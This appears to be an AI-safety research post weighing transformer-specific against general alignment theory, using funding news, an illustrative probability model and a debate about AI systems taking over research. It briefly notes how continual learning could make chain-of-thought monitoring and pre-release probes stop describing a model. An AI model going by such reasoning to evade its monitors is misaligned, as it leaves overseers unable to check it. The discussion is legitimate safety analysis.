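Investors and companies paid for several attempts at a new paradigm in 2026. In June, Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer, announced that he was leaving Google for OpenAI. Less than two years earlier, Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him and his team back (Reuters, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, 2026). 龙 wrote in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”*, citing press reports, that Shazeer would both explore new architectures and continue to develop the transformer, so his move doesn't show which approach OpenAI favors.

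Jerry Tworek, who led work on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, left in January to found Core Automation. The company wants to develop learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and architectures that scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. It also plans to automate its own research. Axios (2026) reported in August that the company was seeking up to $500 million.

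Tworek once thought large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece. He changed his mind after seeing models improve on tasks like those in their training without becoming equally reliable in the real world, he said in an interview covered by 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). He and his co-founder, Rohan Anil, want a model that keeps learning after its release, though they don't insist on abandoning the transformer entirely. Anil also objects to the transformer's limited depth and regards the chain of thought as an inefficient workaround for it.

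The limit that Anil wants to remove makes chain-of-thought monitoring trustworthy. With continual learning, a probe or behavioural test from before release might no longer describe the model a few months later. A company could make both changes and keep attention, so the theory of attention heads might outlast the theory of monitoring.

Other new companies could undermine different assumptions. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million to build systems that need far less data, and might replace gradient descent altogether. David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to focus on reinforcement learning. Sara Hooker, whose Adaption Labs raised $50 million, told Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, that larger models were bringing smaller gains because of "saturation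 in the architecture".

Adaption's "gradient-free learning" is a smaller change than its name suggests. It changes the main model's behaviour while the model is answering, for example by choosing among small add-on networks, but leaves the model's weights fixed. Gradient descent would still have produced the main model, so theories of learning would still apply to it.

These investments show that experienced researchers think a shift is worth pursuing, but not that they will succeed. A small chance of a very large return can justify investing in a startup, so investors might put in even $500 million while thinking success is unlikely. The investments are still some evidence against the idea that nobody will develop an alternative until scaling stalls.

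### An illustrative model

The following model uses invented numbers to show how a forecast could affect the choice of theory. Let $p$ be the chance of a paradigm shift before transformative AI. Suppose a project in transformer-specific theory helps to make that AI safe with probability 0.5 if there is no shift and 0.1 if there is one, while a project in general theory helps with probability 0.15 either way. The chance that the specific project helps is

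$$0.5(1-p) + 0.1p = 0.5 - 0.4p$$

At $p = 25\%$ this is 0.40, far above 0.15. The two projects are equally good when $0.5 - 0.4p = 0.15$, or $p = 87.5\%$. If $a$ and $b$ are the specific project's chances without and with a shift, and $g$ is the general project's chance, the threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{a-g}{a-b}$$

Under the Lindy formula, the chance that something replaces the transformer within $s$ years is $s/(9+s)$, which reaches the 87.5% threshold only after 63 years. The general project is therefore the better choice only if transformative AI is more than 63 years away.

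| Assumption | $a$ | $b$ | $g$ | Threshold | Years for Lindy to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 87.5% | 63 |
| Specific theory helps less without a shift | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 75% | 27 |
| Specific theory hardly transfers | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 73% | 24 |
| General theory is more tractable | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 62.5% | 15 |
| General theory is much more tractable | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 50% | 9 |
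| Specific theory transfers as well as general theory works | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 100% | Never |

The choice depends more on how tractable general theory is than on any plausible change in the forecast. Doubling $g$ from 0.15 to 0.30 lowers the threshold to the median forecast for someone who expects transformative AI in nine years. Better transfer of specific methods raises the threshold. If they work after a shift as often as general theory does, the specific project is at least as good as the general one at every value of $p$.

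The model gives success the same value with or without a shift, which may be wrong. If success is worth three times as much after a shift, perhaps because few people have prepared for one, the threshold falls from 87.5% to 70%.

### Before or after AI does the research?

The model also treats all shifts alike, whether people or AI systems are doing most of the research when they happen. This was at issue when Wentworth and a critic debated whether steady progress on current models accumulates. The critic pointed out that in many fields people improve small parts that combine easily. Better data, optimizers and chips each make AI more capable, and their effects roughly multiply. Ten independent 5% improvements make a system 63% better.

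Wentworth replied that this works in deep learning only because someone has already solved its central problems. If a field still has a problem that its paradigm can't solve, progress on smaller problems probably won't carry over to the paradigm that does solve it. In the multiplication, one factor is still zero, so improving the others leaves the product at zero. The critic doubted that AI safety is such a field, and noted that people often fail to recognize when a central problem has been solved.

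Wentworth considered it extremely obvious that a paradigm shift would come before superintelligence. The critic was less sure, but thought it mattered more whether the shift would come before AI systems could take over research from humans. If it came later, people would need to align only the AI systems doing the research, which could then deal with the new paradigm.

The difference can reverse the model's answer. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a shift, made up of 30% before AI takes over most research and 60% after. If specific theory helps with probability 0.1 in the first case but 0.4 in the second, because it makes the AI researchers trustworthy, its overall chance is

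$$0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.32$$

This is more than twice the 0.15 for general theory. If specific theory helps with probability only 0.1 after any shift, its chance falls to 0.14, slightly below that of general theory.

Wentworth would favour the lower figure. He worries about "slop", research that looks good on a quick review but isn't. He thinks people who don't understand what generalizes beyond the current paradigm couldn't recognize alignment research that doesn't generalize. The critic answered that people could assess the AI systems' general judgment and honesty without checking that particular research. Wentworth thought that verifying such work, and making sure that the AI's more powerful successors stay aligned, was already the core of the problem.

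The handover may be close. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in 2026, in a passage Lockwood quotes, that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. The Lindy formula gives an 18% chance that something will replace the transformer within two years, so on these figures a shift would more likely come after the handover. But once AI systems do the searching for new architectures, the transformer's past lifetime will be a poor guide to how much longer it lasts.

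### Dividing the effort

Comparing two projects makes it look as though everyone should choose the better one. In practice, the first few researchers on a theory usually contribute more than the hundredth. Suppose each doubling of the number of researchers adds the same amount of value, in proportion to the theory's chance of helping. The best division then puts researchers on each theory in proportion to that chance. With the starting values, the share for specific theory is:

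- 77% if a shift is impossible;
- 73% if its chance is 25%;
- 67% if its chance is 50%;
- 40% if it is certain.

Under this assumption, people who disagree widely about the forecast should still divide effort in fairly similar ways. Someone who follows Lindy's Law and someone who sees a 50% chance of a shift should both want about two thirds to three quarters of researchers to work on specific theory.

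The next researcher should join whichever kind of theory has less than its share of researchers. At a 25% chance of a shift, ten people on general theory would be too many only if fewer than 27 worked on specific theory. Shallow Review estimated that natural abstraction had one to ten full-time researchers. That is only one general programme, and a proper comparison would need to count the others. But the leading AI companies have a commercial reason to study their own models and much less reason to fund theories of agency. An outside funder might therefore do more good by supporting general theory, even if it thinks specific theory is more valuable overall.

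Research doesn't always have diminishing returns. A theory may be of little use until someone completes a central proof. In that case, spreading researchers thinly over many programmes would waste their effort. How serious this problem is depends partly on whether AI systems could finish the work.

Researchers may also be able to influence which paradigm comes next. Some want to develop a safer kind of AI that companies could switch to if current models show signs of misalignment. Skeptics doubt that it could compete, and one asked for a historical case of people choosing a less competitive technology because it was safer. Others cited the restrictions on leaded petrol and on CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer. General theory would be more valuable if it could guide the design of such an alternative. A company could also choose not to make a dangerous shift. Amodei, who doubts that continual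 learning is necessary, has suggested that leaving it out might make AI safer.

The case for starting general theory early depends on how much warning a shift would give. The transformer appeared five years before ChatGPT, which would have been enough time for many researchers to change direction. Alexander thinks companies spent most of those years scaling up, and that they could now give a new paradigm enormous computing power almost immediately. If scaling stalled, he thinks there would be a few months of confusion while companies tried the proposals they already had. Researchers who had worked only on transformers would then have only months to learn how the new systems work.
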